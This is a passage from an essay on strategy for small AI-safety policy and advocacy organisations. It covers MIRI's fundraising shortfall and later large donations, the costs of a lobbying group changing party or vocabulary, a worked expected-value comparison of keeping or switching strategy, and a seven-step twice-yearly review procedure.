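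Donors also had less evidence to judge by. When one asked how to evaluate the new projects, MIRI replied that its past work was little guide because it planned to try things it hadn't tried before. Its 2025 fundraiser fell short of its $6 million target. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) then reported an anonymous gift of $2.9 million and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Most groups that miss a fundraising target can't expect gifts that large.

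A lobbying group has more to lose, because its relationships are personal. An aide who has worked with it for two years won't necessarily take calls from its replacement. Officials also notice when a group's arguments change with the government. Leicht imagined an expert in "AI security" arriving in Congress, where everyone recognises them as last year's expert in "AI safety". A group can explain a real change in its proposals, but it loses trust with both parties if it has changed only its vocabulary.

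The most tempting mistake is to build a strategy around the election that has just happened. A group that replaced its Democratic staff with Republicans in January 2025 would have been poorly placed by November 2026. One that replaces its Republican staff with Democrats now would have few allies among the Republicans whose votes a bill needs in 2027, and may regret the change in 2029. AI companies can follow the winners because they can afford lobbyists in both parties, and Haven describes them as rushing back towards the Democrats. A group with six staff may have to choose one party.

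Staying with a strategy can also waste time on work that won't succeed. A rough calculation can compare staying with switching. Suppose a sound strategy is worth 10 units a year, and a group has three useful years left before the decisions it cares about. After one defeat it is 54% confident in its present strategy, so staying is worth 0.54 × 10 × 3, or about 16. It is 70% confident in a new strategy but needs a year to build it, so switching is worth 0.7 × 10 × 2, or 14. It should stay, even though the new strategy is more likely to be sound. If its confidence were down to 41% after a third defeat, with the same three years left, staying would be worth about 12 and it should switch.

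With six useful years left, switching would be the better choice after the first defeat, by 35 to about 32. This complicates LintzA's argument that short timelines are a reason to rethink everything. Short timelines are a good reason to drop a plan that can't produce anything for five years. But they also leave less time to recover from a change of plan, so a plan that could succeed within two years deserves more patience.

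### A procedure for review

A small organisation could do the following in a day, twice a year:

1. Fix the dates in advance, and add a review about a month after any election or major incident. By then the first explanations will have met some evidence, as the November 2026 exit polls on AI soon did.
2. Reread the written theory of change and the forecasts made at the last review, with their probabilities, before discussing how things are going.
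3. For each surprise, decide whether a step failed, the surroundings changed or the goal was wrong. If the staff can't agree, ask what they would expect to see in the next six months under each explanation.
4. Estimate how likely the result was if the strategy is sound and if it isn't, and adjust confidence by that much and no more.
5. Compare the strategy with the best alternative, counting the months a switch would take and the relationships it would cost.
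6. Change the smallest part that would fix the problem. A group whose sponsor lost an election needs a new sponsor before it needs a new policy. If it does leave a field, it should hand its contacts and drafts to somebody who is staying.
7. Ask whoever disagrees most with the decision to write down why, as Thiergart did, along with what would show that they were right. Read it at the next review.
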